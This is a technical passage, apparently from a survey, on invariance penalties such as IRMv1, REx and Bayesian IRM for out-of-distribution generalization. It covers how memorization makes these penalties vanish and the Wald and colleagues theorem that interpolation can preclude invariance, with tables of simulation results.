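IRMv1 has a further problem near β = 0, where its penalty is roughly β² times the average squared correlation between the feature and the label. That average is positive even for an invariant feature. REx instead uses the variance of the correlation across environments, which is zero for an invariant feature. For the invariant feature in the two-feature problem, the IRMv1 penalty is 0 at β = 0, rises to 0.0256 at β = 0.4 and returns to 0 at the correct value of 0.8. With a penalty weight of 100, training that starts near zero can get stuck at β ≈ 0.006, because increasing β further would lower the loss but raise the penalty. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of conflict. It may also be why training without the penalty at first can help.

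In small samples, the average of a stable feature differs slightly between environments by chance, and a matching penalty then suppresses that feature. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, this chance variation was about 0.029 with 256 examples per environment and 0.0005 with 8,192. At a penalty strength of 100, it added 2.9 to the pressure on the stable feature's weight with 256 examples, compared with 0.2 from weight decay. With 8,192 examples, it added only 0.05.

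They also trained networks on MNIST digits with a bright corner marker that predicted the label in training and the opposite label in testing. A quarter of the labels were wrong. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When all four environments contained the same 43,370 digits, REx reached 0.735 and ERM 0.215. When each environment had its own 10,840 digits, REx reached 0.545. Training made about 6 passes over the images in the first case and 24 in the second, so memorization may have contributed to the decline. Chance differences between the digits in each environment could also have caused it. Wang and colleagues' theory, which describes a few features under weight decay, doesn't cover the memorization of single examples.

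### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A penalty near zero at the end of training doesn't establish that the network memorized its data, because the penalty is also near zero in the two-feature problem with unlimited data. Recomputing the penalty on new examples from the training environments would distinguish the two cases.

| Explanation | Penalty on training examples | Penalty on new examples from the same environments | What should help |
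|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Near zero | Clearly positive | A smaller network or more data |
| Condition too weak | Near zero | Near zero | A stricter condition, such as adding REx |
| Conflict with the loss | Low only where the loss is high | About the same | Other weights or another optimizer |
| Misleading model selection | Differs between runs | Differs between runs | Another choice among the same runs |
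| No unstable feature in the data | Low | Low | Nothing, since there is nothing to remove |

Gradient directions also help distinguish conflict between the objectives from memorization. When the objectives conflict, a step that lowers the loss raises the penalty, whereas in a network that is memorizing confidently, the same step lowers both. Chen and colleagues found conflicting gradients across several penalties and penalty weights, but a network could have conflicting gradients early in training and memorize later. A decisive experiment would be to train networks of several sizes on a WILDS dataset, with fixed and with adaptive penalty weights, and record training accuracy and both penalties throughout. If a new optimizer restored accuracy while the network still fitted every training label, memorization could not have been the main obstacle.

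Research on fairness comes closer to providing such evidence. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained large networks for face recognition and medical diagnosis with added fairness objectives. The networks overfitted those objectives, so fairness on the training data did not carry over reliably to new people. The same mechanism affects invariance penalties, so this is evidence that memorization is a problem outside Colored MNIST, though it doesn't establish that memorization caused the ties in DomainBed.

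### Repeated passes and single passes

Memorization can disable a penalty only if the network has enough trainable parameters and makes enough passes over the same examples. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* trained a linear classifier for roughly 60 to 90 passes over the three main datasets, but the classifier had too few parameters to memorize them. Memorization is harder to rule out for the biographies, because some environments may have had as few as 1,000 examples.

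A network is most likely to memorize its training data when the whole network is fine-tuned on a small dataset. Two of the clinical datasets that Tan and colleagues used have 4,405 and 16,282 examples. DistilBERT, the language model that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* kept frozen, is small by current standards but still has about 66 million parameters. Training all of them for many passes over a few thousand notes could fit every label, including the wrong ones. Stopping after a few passes, or training only a small part of the network, makes this less likely.

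Memorization can also weaken a penalty before the network has fitted all its training data. Suppose a network has perfectly fitted a random share r of each environment's examples and treats the rest as it would new ones. The fitted examples contribute nothing to the gradient, so the gradient is 1 − r times its population value and the IRMv1 penalty is (1 − r)² times its own. The penalty therefore falls to 81% of its population value when a tenth of the examples are memorized, and to 1% when nine tenths are. Real networks tend to memorize the exceptions to their shared features first, so their penalties need not follow this curve.

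Developers commonly pretrain language models with a single pass over a very large corpus. Most examples are then new to the network when it computes their loss, so a penalty computed on each new batch still estimates the population penalty, except on passages that recur in the corpus. But developers who add an invariance penalty only during fine-tuning, with many passes over a small labelled set, lose this protection against memorization.

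## The stronger claim that models which fit perfectly cannot be invariant

Once an invariance penalty has vanished, the objective no longer favors any zero-loss model over another. Wald and colleagues show that, for a family of linear classification problems, a better optimizer or a new penalty can't solve this. They prove that no learning rule can be relied on for invariance if it separates the training data with a chosen positive margin. Yet an invariant separator exists in these problems, and a rule that doesn't try to separate the data can achieve low error in every environment.

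Earlier work examined single interpolating classifiers. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) showed that one maximum-margin classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs, has a higher robust error than a regularized classifier even when the labels contain no noise. Wald and colleagues' theorem covers every linear classifier with a large enough margin, however it was trained.

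### A model with one invariant and one spurious direction

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a vector of d numbers:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. The vector μ_c points along the invariant feature, which Wald and colleagues call the core feature, and μ_s points along the spurious feature. The two vectors are perpendicular and have lengths r_c and r_s. The parameter θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. Of the N training examples, N₁ come from an environment with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ come from an environment with a different value, θ₂.

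A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Call w·μ_c its core weight and w·μ_s its spurious weight. Its error rate in an environment with correlation θ is

error(θ) = Q( (w·μ_c + θ·w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The table compares two classifiers, with weights in units of σ‖w‖.

| Core weight | Spurious weight | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = −1 |
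|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

These classifiers perform identically where the spurious correlation is at full strength and very differently where it reverses. The robust error is the largest error over all θ from −1 to 1. It is at least 50% exactly when the absolute value of the spurious weight is at least as large as the core weight. A strictly invariant classifier has no spurious weight, so its error is the same at every θ. The classifier in the top row uses the spurious feature, so it is not invariant, but its robust error is only 15.9%. A robust error of 50% is therefore a more serious failure than using the spurious feature.

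The theorem also needs a measure of margin that is comparable across dimensions. A classifier separates the training data with normalized margin γ if

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖ ≥ γ·√(σ²d)

for every training example i. The factor √(σ²d) is roughly the length of the noise in one example, which grows with the dimension.

### The three parts of the theorem

Theorem 1 applies to any sample sizes N₁ and N₂ above 65, any margin γ up to 1/(4√N), any positive target error ε, and any θ₂ greater than −N₁γ/√(288N₂). For each such choice, there are values of r_c, r_s, σ and d, with d larger than N, for which three statements each hold with probability at least 99%.

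1. Invariance is attainable. A two-stage algorithm that doesn't interpolate learns a classifier with a robust error below ε.
2. Interpolation is attainable. The average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set separates the data with a normalized margin above 1/(4√N).
3. Interpolation precludes invariance. Suppose the directions μ_c and μ_s are random. Then any classifier that a learner computes from the training data, and that separates the data with normalized margin γ, has a robust error of at least 50%.

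The first two parts keep the third from being trivial. Without them, it might be impossible to learn the invariant feature, or for any classifier to separate the data.

The margin is chosen first, and the signal strengths depend on it. The theorem therefore shows that there is a hard problem for every positive margin, however small, but not that a single problem is hard for all positive margins. It also doesn't establish that interpolation fails on every dataset. The paper's original subtitle, "Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance", describes this result accurately. The conference version has a stronger subtitle, "Interpolation and Invariance are Fundamentally at Odds".

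### How fitting each example adds spurious weight

The proof splits the classifier into a part built from the training inputs and a remainder. Scale w to length 1 and choose units in which σ² = 1/d, so that the noise in each example has length close to 1. Then

w = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢxᵢ + u

where u is perpendicular to every training input.

The remainder u does not affect any training prediction. The training data contain no information about where μ_c and μ_s point outside the space that the inputs span, so u can align with them only by chance. The dot product of a fixed unit vector with a random one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The remainder therefore adds only about r_s/√d to the spurious weight and r_c/√d to the core weight, and both contributions become negligible as d grows.

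That leaves the coefficients βᵢ. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. If the two signals are also weak enough compared with the noise, each training input is nearly perpendicular to the others, and yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is close to βᵢ. A margin of γ therefore requires every βᵢ to be at least about γ. Because w has length 1, the squares of the βᵢ sum to at most about 1, so the largest possible normalized margin is about 1/√N, reached when all the coefficients are equal.

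Every training example contains the core direction, and every example from the first environment also contains the spurious direction at full strength. Fitting an example by giving it a positive coefficient adds both directions to the classifier. Let A₁ and A₂ be the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. Then, approximately,

core weight = r_c²(A₁ + A₂)

spurious weight = r_s²(A₁ + θ₂A₂)

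The margin requires A₁ to be at least N₁γ, and the limit on the length of w keeps A₂ below √N₂. With θ₂ = 0, these two bounds give

spurious weight / core weight ≥ (r_s²/r_c²) / (1 + √N₂/(N₁γ))

The robust error is at least 50% when the right-hand side is 1 or more. Proposition 1 of Wald and colleagues makes this rigorous when r_s²/r_c² exceeds a constant multiple of 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ), the dimension is large enough, and the signals are weak enough.

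With 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second, the approximate threshold for r_s²/r_c² is 2.5 at a margin of 1/120 and 13.5 at a margin of 1/1,000. If a smaller margin is allowed, a learner can give the 800 examples tiny coefficients and build most of the classifier from the other 100, in which the spurious feature is uninformative. When r_s²/r_c² is 4, such a classifier can separate the data and still put more weight on the core feature than on the spurious one. The theorem's result extends to such classifiers only if the spurious feature is made stronger or the core feature weaker.

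*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a similar mechanism during training. A model first learns the spurious feature because it works for the majority of examples. If the inputs contain little noise unique to individual examples, the model can fit the minority examples only by relying more on the core feature, and it then generalizes to new minority examples. If there is a lot of this noise, the model can use it to memorize the minority examples without moving its decision boundary.

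### Why the directions must be random

Part 3 would be false if the directions were fixed and known. A programmer who knew μ_s could subtract the component along it from every input before training, and the resulting classifier would put no weight on the spurious direction, however closely it fitted the data. This is possible in Colored MNIST, where a network trained on images with the colour removed can memorize the digits without using colour.

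Such a separator can exist. Suppose, for example, that there are 100,000 dimensions, σ = 1, r_c² = 10 and r_s² = 40, with 800 examples at θ₁ = 1 and 100 at θ₂ = 0. The sum of yᵢxᵢ has a core weight of about 9,000, a spurious weight of about 32,000 and a length of about 11,100. Removing its component along μ_s leaves the core weight unchanged and reduces the length to about 9,900. As classifiers, both vectors almost certainly separate all 900 training examples.

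| Classifier | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of yᵢxᵢ | 0.01% | 21% | 98% |
| Same, with μ_s removed | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The classifier in the bottom row is invariant and interpolates, but constructing it requires the exact direction μ_s. The data provide only a noisy estimate of μ_s, which is the difference between the average yᵢxᵢ in the two environments. This difference equals μ_s plus noise, and here the noise is about five times as long as μ_s.

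For any particular pair of directions, some learning rule would succeed by always removing the right component, so a claim about every learning rule has to consider many possible directions. Part 3 shows that any rule that always reaches the margin fails with 99% probability, averaged over the random directions. For each such rule, there must therefore be a particular pair for which it fails with at least that probability. A rule that assumes a particular μ_s in advance can still succeed on problems where that assumption is correct.

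The limit applies even to learners with unlimited computing time. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou and colleagues found a different, computational obstacle. They hide the invariant direction among many coordinates and add one spurious coordinate whose relation to the label varies by environment. Exhaustive search can identify the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but it takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem that they assume is hard. This result holds with only two environments and whether or not the learner interpolates, but unlike Theorem 1, it depends on that unproved assumption.

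### The same classifier can be benign and malign

The title *Malign Overfitting* refers to benign overfitting, in which an overparameterized model fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predicts well on new data from the same source. According to *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024), Bartlett and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 and gave conditions under which the shortest weight vector that fits the data perfectly has almost no excess error. Later work extended the idea to ridge regression and shallow nonlinear networks. But the same paper cites experiments in which neural networks that fit their training data perfectly did not overfit benignly because their inputs had too few dimensions.

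High dimension can make memorization harmless for the same reason it makes the remainder u negligible. The noise in a new example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in each training example, so the corrections that fit the training noise barely affect the new prediction. In contrast, contributions along directions that many examples share add up.

In the 100,000-dimensional example, the sum of yᵢxᵢ fits every training example yet makes only about one error in 9,000 on new examples from the first environment, so the overfitting is benign there. But many training examples also share the spurious direction, so it accumulates in the sum too, and the same weight vector is wrong 98% of the time when the spurious correlation reverses. Good performance on new data from the training environments therefore doesn't imply a low robust error.

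Benign overfitting can persist under some changes in the data. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove this for ridge regression under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the label does not. Their result requires the covariance of the new inputs to have a suitable structure. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) finds that under large shifts, however, an estimator that is nearly optimal on the original distribution keeps an excess error that doesn't vanish as the data grow. In the model of Wald and colleagues, the relation between the spurious feature and the label changes, so guarantees for covariate shift don't apply.

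### Simulations with existing methods

Wald and colleagues ran their simulations with CORAL and MMD on data from this model, with a spurious signal twice as long as the core signal. On the same 800 and 100 examples, they also trained linear classifiers with ERM, IRMv1, REx and group DRO. They increased the number of dimensions and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds.

In low dimensions, where the classifiers could not fit every example, the invariance methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy, and their robust accuracy became similar to ERM's. The two-stage algorithm, which didn't interpolate, kept its robust accuracy on the same data, so the added dimensions alone don't explain why the other methods failed.

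The results for MMD and CORAL support the stronger claim in particular. Their penalties need not vanish at a perfect fit, so the vanishing-penalty argument doesn't predict that they fail, whereas Theorem 1 makes no reference to the penalty. IRMv1's convergence to the maximum-margin classifier also leads to a prediction of failure, since that classifier has the largest margin available.

The simulations also suggest that the proof is conservative. The methods failed with a spurious signal twice as long, which gives r_s²/r_c² = 4, whereas the constants in the proof require a ratio of roughly 80. This failure is not surprising, because the approximate calculation gives a threshold of only 2.5 for these sample sizes at a margin of 1/120. But the simulations tested only six training methods, so they don't extend the theorem's claim about all learning rules to a ratio of 4.

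### When the core feature is at least as strong

The result depends on the strength of the spurious feature. Every coefficient βᵢ in a separator is positive, and θ₂ lies between −1 and 1, so A₁ + θ₂A₂ cannot exceed A₁ + A₂ in magnitude. If r_s is no larger than r_c, the spurious weight cannot exceed the core weight. To the accuracy of this approximation, the robust error is then at most 50% for every separator with a positive margin, although it may be only slightly below 50%.

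*Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) analyses this case in detail. It uses the same Gaussian model, with θ = 1 for a majority group and θ = −1 for a minority, and assumes that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. The largest error always occurs at θ = 1 or θ = −1, so the paper's worst-group error equals the robust error of Wald and colleagues.

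They study the shortest weight vector that fits adjusted labels. Dividing a minority example's label by a number below 1 gives that example a larger margin, whereas multiplying its loss by a weight has no effect on the maximum-margin limit. When the two signals are equally strong, the errors vanish once the squared total signal strength, (r_c² + r_s²)², exceeds a multiple of the quantities in the table. The table assumes 100,000 dimensions and 200 examples, 10 of them in the minority.

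| Label adjustment | Majority error vanishes | Minority error vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | d/n = 500 | dn/n₋² = 200,000 |
| In proportion to group size | d/n₋ = 10,000 | d/n₋ = 10,000 |

Here n is the total number of examples and n₋ is the number in the minority. The adjustment divides the squared signal strength that the minority needs by 20 and multiplies the majority's by 20. With either choice, a classifier in this model that fits every training example can still have a robust error close to zero if the signal is strong enough.

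Ridge regularization, a form of weight decay, changes only the constants in these bounds. It lowered the worst-group error in Lai and Muthukumar's simulations, but the error still depended on dimension and group sizes in the same way. Without a spurious feature, their formula reduces to the known error rate for benign overfitting.

### Environments with opposite correlations

The adjustment works so well partly because the spurious correlation reverses in the minority. With 800 examples at θ₁ = 1 and 100 at θ₂ = −1, giving each minority example eight times the coefficient of a majority example makes A₁ equal to A₂. The spurious contributions then cancel for any direction μ_s and any strength of the spurious feature. Up to approximation error, the resulting classifier separates the data with a normalized margin of about 1/85. A learner needs only the environment labels to construct this classifier.

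This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the condition on θ₂ excludes it. At a margin of 1/120 and these sample sizes, the theorem requires θ₂ to be above about −0.04. Without the factor of 288 that the proof introduces, the limit would be about −0.67. The theorem allows every θ₂ down to −1 only if the second environment supplies fewer than about one example for every 4,600 in the first. So the theorem doesn't apply when the correlation reverses in a reasonably large environment.

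Many real datasets are less favourable. In the original Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in most examples from both training environments, so no positive weighting of the environments makes the average correlation between colour and label zero. Theorem 1 is most relevant to data like this, where a spurious cue correlates with the label in the same direction, or not at all, in every training environment.

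### Perfect fit with fewer parameters than examples

The theorem requires more dimensions than examples, but models can rely on spurious features even when this condition isn't met. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input determined the label exactly. Another was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. The rest were noise. ERM reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy, even though the invariant input alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

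The maximum-margin classifier puts weight on the spurious input because that input is large, so a small weight is enough. It uses the noise inputs to correct the 10% of examples that the spurious input gets wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that this classifier can rely more on the spurious input than on the invariant one even when there are more examples than dimensions. The failure comes from maximizing the margin, not from separating the training data.

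They also prove that a different preference avoids the failure. If a linear classifier in this problem gives every training example the same positive margin, and there are fewer dimensions than examples, it must use only the invariant input. Equal margins amount to 1,000 equations in 300 unknowns, and only a classifier that uses just the invariant input satisfies them all. This classifier fits the data perfectly and is perfectly invariant, and finding it requires no prior knowledge of which input is spurious.

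With more dimensions than examples, the equations no longer have a single solution, and a classifier that relies on the spurious input can use the noise inputs to equalize its margins. The guarantee also requires a noiseless invariant feature. In Wald and colleagues' model, noise affects the core direction too, so a classifier that uses only this direction has unequal margins. Puli and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Theorem 1, but it shows that perfect fit and invariance can coexist.

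### Looser fit is not always safer

Fitting the training data less closely does not always reduce reliance on spurious features, though Theorem 1 might suggest that it does. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the labels depend only on the core inputs, which are correlated with the spurious inputs. The paper measures reliance on the spurious inputs by replacing the core inputs with unrelated ones and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

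With more examples than inputs, unregularized linear regression has an average covariance of zero, because its weights equal the true ones plus an error due only to label noise. Ridge regression generally has a positive covariance. For example, suppose a core input and a spurious input each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and the label equals the core input plus noise. With unlimited data, unregularized regression gives the core input a weight of 1 and the spurious input a weight of 0. A ridge penalty of 0.1 changes these weights to 0.81 and 0.14, because spreading weight across correlated inputs gives a smaller sum of squared weights than putting it all on one.

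Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the ridge penalty with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious inputs. Tuning regularization on data from that distribution can therefore make a model less invariant. Their result doesn't contradict Wald and colleagues', since an unregularized regression doesn't interpolate when noisy examples outnumber inputs. But they link the two regimes by showing that an overparameterized model with a layer of fixed random features behaves like a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the number of parameters. They use this equivalence to calculate how much such a model relies on the spurious inputs.

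### From linear classifiers to networks

The proof depends on the fact that a linear classifier can memorize an example effectively only by adding a multiple of the example's whole input, including the spurious part, to its weights. A nonlinear network can respond to a detail peculiar to one photograph without giving more weight to the background, much as the memorizer in the four-example problem adds corrections to the invariant feature. A network that otherwise uses only the animal's shape could therefore memorize the exceptions and remain nearly invariant on new images.

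Training may not produce such a network. The theorem's mechanism could apply directly to a linear classifier trained on the features of a large frozen network, provided that the features outnumber the examples and resemble the Gaussian model. When training also changes the features, the network may or may not learn to represent single examples separately from the background. In the Colored MNIST experiments, networks memorized their data and still used colour, which shows that ordinary training doesn't reliably achieve this separation.

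## Averaging over many classifiers as a Bayesian remedy

Lin and colleagues proposed a remedy, Bayesian IRM, in the same paper that proved the penalty can vanish. IRMv1 computes its penalty from a single classifier, whereas Bayesian IRM uses a probability distribution over classifiers, so classifiers that fit the training data less well also contribute to it. On small versions of Colored MNIST, Bayesian IRM recovered most of the accuracy that the other invariance methods had lost.

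### A distribution for each environment

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over parameter values chosen before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data produces a posterior, which gives more probability to values that explain the data well. With few examples, the posterior is wide because many classifiers explain them about equally well, and it narrows as examples accumulate.

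Bayesian IRM treats only the classifier this way. The feature extractor Φ remains an ordinary network with one value for each parameter. Given the extractor's features, each environment e has its own posterior over classifiers, and the pooled data give a shared one. If the features are invariant, the same classifiers explain the labels in every environment, so all the posteriors should be close. If the features include grass, the posterior from the country where 90% of cows stand on pasture gives grass more weight than the posterior from the country where 80% do.

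The objective compares these posteriors through the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigns to the observed labels, or minus the cross-entropy loss:

maximize over Φ: Σₑ { Sₑ + λ · (Sₑ − Oₑ) }

Sₑ is the average log-likelihood of environment e's labels under classifiers drawn from the shared posterior, and Oₑ is the same average under classifiers drawn from the environment's own posterior. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The penalty, Oₑ − Sₑ, is large when classifiers fitted to one environment predict its labels much better than the shared ones do.

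InvRat's penalty has the same form but uses two single predictors instead of the two distributions. Lin and colleagues argue that a single best-fitting classifier is unstable when data are scarce, and that a posterior is less prone to overfitting.

They also prove that the penalty goes to zero for features without spurious information as the number of examples in each environment grows. The proof assumes that the features and labels have the same distribution in every environment. The IRM condition is weaker, since it allows one hospital to see more severe cases than another as long as the features relate to the label in the same way at both.

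### The approximations and the algorithm

Exact posteriors are too expensive to compute for large models, so Lin and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for a good approximation. They give each classifier parameter an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance. For environment e, they choose the Gaussian q that maximizes

E_q[log-likelihood of environment e's labels] − KL(q ‖ prior)

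where the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from the prior, a Gaussian centred on zero. For the shared posterior, they maximize the sum of this expression over all environments.

The averages Sₑ and Oₑ then come from random draws, whose noise can hide the difference between the two distributions. Suppose the shared mean is 1.00, an environment's own mean is 1.01, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two independent draws then has a standard deviation of about 0.28, far larger than the 0.01 difference between the means. Lin and colleagues therefore add the same random noise to both means, so the two draws differ by exactly 0.01 and most of the randomness cancels when the method subtracts one log-likelihood from the other. They prove that the variance of the estimated penalty goes to zero as the sample grows if the noise is shared, but not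 if it is independent.

Fitting a posterior for every environment at every training step would also be slow. The method replaces each full fit with one gradient step on that environment's loss, starting from the shared mean, and keeps the shared variance. If the derivative of the average loss at the shared mean is −0.1, the step raises the environment's mean by 0.1 and lowers its loss by about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The penalty is therefore approximately a squared gradient, as in IRMv1, but the gradient is averaged over noisy classifiers.

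Each round of training has five steps.

1. Draw a batch of examples from every training environment and compute their features.
2. Update the shared distribution over classifiers using all the batches.
3. For each environment, move the shared mean one gradient step to get that environment's own distribution.
4. Draw random noise and add the same noise to the shared mean and to each environment's mean.
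5. Compute the log-likelihoods of the resulting classifiers and adjust the feature extractor to raise the objective.

Lin and colleagues also describe a simpler implementation for step 2. As in IRMv1, the classifier is one number that multiplies the network's output. They fix its mean at 1 and treat its variance as a hyperparameter. Training took 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 for the small Colored MNIST network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18. Predictions on new images need no random draws, so they take no extra computation.

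### Accuracy with few images and wide networks

The table shows test accuracy on Colored MNIST for networks of width 390, next to that of a network trained with ERM on images without the spurious colour.

| Training images | Bayesian IRM | ERM without colour |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 69.97% | 72.45% |
| 40,000 | 69.47% | 71.61% |
| 30,000 | 69.06% | 70.19% |
| 20,000 | 67.02% | 69.45% |
| 15,000 | 66.78% | 68.11% |
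| 10,000 | 66.40% | 66.99% |
| 5,000 | 60.01% | 64.15% |

With 5,000 images, Bayesian IRM reached 60.01% accuracy and IRMv1 reached 26.19%. With the standard 50,000, Bayesian IRM led IRMv1 by 2.5 points and REx by less than one, so the method helps mainly when data are scarce. It was also much less sensitive to network width than REx. With 10,000 images, increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 lowered Bayesian IRM's accuracy from 67.4% to 63.5% and REx's by about 23 points.

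Recolouring the test images measured invariance more directly. As training continued, Bayesian IRM's non-invariant indicator and penalty both fell towards zero, whereas the other methods' indicators stayed at 20–40% after their penalties had vanished.

Bayesian IRM succeeded largely by not memorizing its training data. With 10,000 images, it ended at 66.67% accuracy on the training set and 66.40% on the test set. Memorizing labels or following colour would have raised only the training accuracy, so the gap of 0.27 points suggests that the method did little of either.

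It also fitted the digits loosely. Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, a network that ignores colour and recognizes the digit class on a share a of images has an accuracy of 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a). Its training accuracy of 66.67% therefore corresponds to recognizing about 83% of the digits. A loose fit alone would not have produced its test accuracy, since IRMv1 with strong weight decay had about the same training accuracy but a test accuracy 17 points lower.

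Lin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on two datasets of composite images. ColoredObject places eight classes of objects on coloured backgrounds, and CifarMnist combines photographs with spurious handwritten digits. In both datasets, the spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in testing. Both also have 10% label noise.

| Method | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
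|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.8% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 | 71.4% | 51.3% |
| REx | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| InvRat | 73.5% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 85.3% | 83.7% |

Bayesian IRM beat the other invariance methods by 4.6 and 7.0 points, but on CifarMnist it remained 24 points below a network trained without the spurious digit. The CifarMnist comparison also depends heavily on the training setup. Lin, Lian and Zhang had earlier trained a ResNet-18 on very similar images, where ERM also scored 39.5%, but IRMv1 reached 70.8% and one version of InvRat 77.6%. Their second training environment had a somewhat stronger spurious correlation, which should have made the task harder, if anything. The example command in their code trains InvRat for 100 passes over the data with a penalty weight of 100, whereas the Bayesian paper used 1,000 training steps and a weight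 of 10,000. A better-tuned ordinary penalty might therefore have matched or beaten Bayesian IRM on this dataset.

### Which parts produce the gain

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using 20,000 Colored MNIST images and a width of 390.

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.02% |
| Full fit for each environment instead of one step | 67.32% |
| Independent noise instead of shared noise | 63.86% |
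| Single classifiers, each fully fitted | 57.26% |

The one-step update is a shortcut that lowers performance slightly, by 0.3 points, so it is not the source of the improvement. Shared noise adds about 3 points.

The last row removes the distributions, the shared noise and the one-step update together. Single classifiers have no noise to share, so the last row is best compared with the second, which also fits each environment fully. The 10-point difference between them comes from using distributions. With single classifiers the objective becomes InvRat's, and InvRat scored 57.25% with the same data and width. That is almost exactly the last row's score, which supports this reading.

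### A feature extractor that stores the labels

The ablation shows that distributions helped, but not why. In the general form of the method, the feature extractor can memorize the training data, so uncertainty about the classifier does not rule out memorization.

Suppose the extractor recognizes every training image and outputs its label, +1 or −1, as the only feature, and that each label appears equally often in both environments. The classifier then receives identical data from both environments, so their posteriors are identical. The shared posterior maximizes the sum of two identical expressions, so it equals the environment posteriors. Sₑ therefore equals Oₑ in each environment and the penalty is zero, however the network treats new images. The vanishing-penalty argument applies almost unchanged, with equal posteriors in place of equal losses.

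The simpler implementation behaves differently because its noise is fixed. The calculation below is derived from the written description of the method, and Lin and colleagues do not report its result.

Take the two-class logistic loss and suppose the network has memorized its training set, so that every example has the same large margin t. Multiplying the output by a noisy classifier w gives the loss log(1 + e^(−wt)), whose derivative with respect to w is −t·σ(−wt). When t is large, σ(−wt) is close to 0 if w is positive and close to 1 if w is negative. The average derivative is therefore about −t times the probability that w is negative. For a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, this probability is 0.159, so

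average gradient ≈ −0.16t.

Without noise, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. With this noise, the gradient grows in proportion to the margin, because a negative w reverses every prediction, and reversing a more confident prediction produces a larger loss. Confident memorization therefore raises the penalty instead of removing it.

The effect depends strongly on the amount of noise. The table gives the square of the average gradient, which is the penalty to first order, for several standard deviations of the noise.

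| Margin t | No noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.097 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0029 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.000011 | 0.090 | 2.6 |

The first-order values are too high when the gradient is large. At a margin of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the one-step update actually lowers the loss by about 0.86, not 2.6. Like the first-order values, the actual fall grows with the margin.

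At 0.5 the penalty hardly changes between margins of 2 and 10. Multiplied by the usual weight of 10,000, it stays above 600, so confident memorization does not eliminate it. At 0.2 the penalty falls almost as it does without noise, and it keeps falling until the margin reaches about 50. Lin and colleagues tuned the variance but do not report its value, so we cannot tell from their results which column describes their networks.

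A fitted posterior would avoid this problem, because a negative classifier misclassifies every memorized example and so has almost no posterior probability after thousands of examples. By this reasoning, fixed noise is what helps, and Bayesian updating would tend to remove it. The ablation may be evidence against this, since a full fit for each environment did slightly better than the shortcut. If that run also fitted the variances, fixed noise cannot be the explanation, but Lin and colleagues do not say whether it did.

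### The cost of too much noise

More noise is not always better, because the first term of the objective is also an average over noisy classifiers. In Colored MNIST, a predictor that uses only the digit can still have zero penalty at a suitable confidence. The table compares this predictor with one that gives both labels equal probability for every image.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average loss, digit predictor | Average loss, equal probabilities |
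|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Both predictors have zero penalty, so with noise of standard deviation 1, the objective favours the one that ignores its input. Since the trained networks did learn the digit, Lin and colleagues probably used less noise or computed the first term without it.

Noise also penalizes justified confidence. With a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that is equally confident on every example has a nonzero penalty if it is right more than 84% of the time, because the noise reverses its predictions 16% of the time. This limit is harmless when the digit predicts only 75% of the labels. But on a clean dataset where the animal's shape determines the label, the method would penalize the classifier it is supposed to find. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the limit to about 98%.

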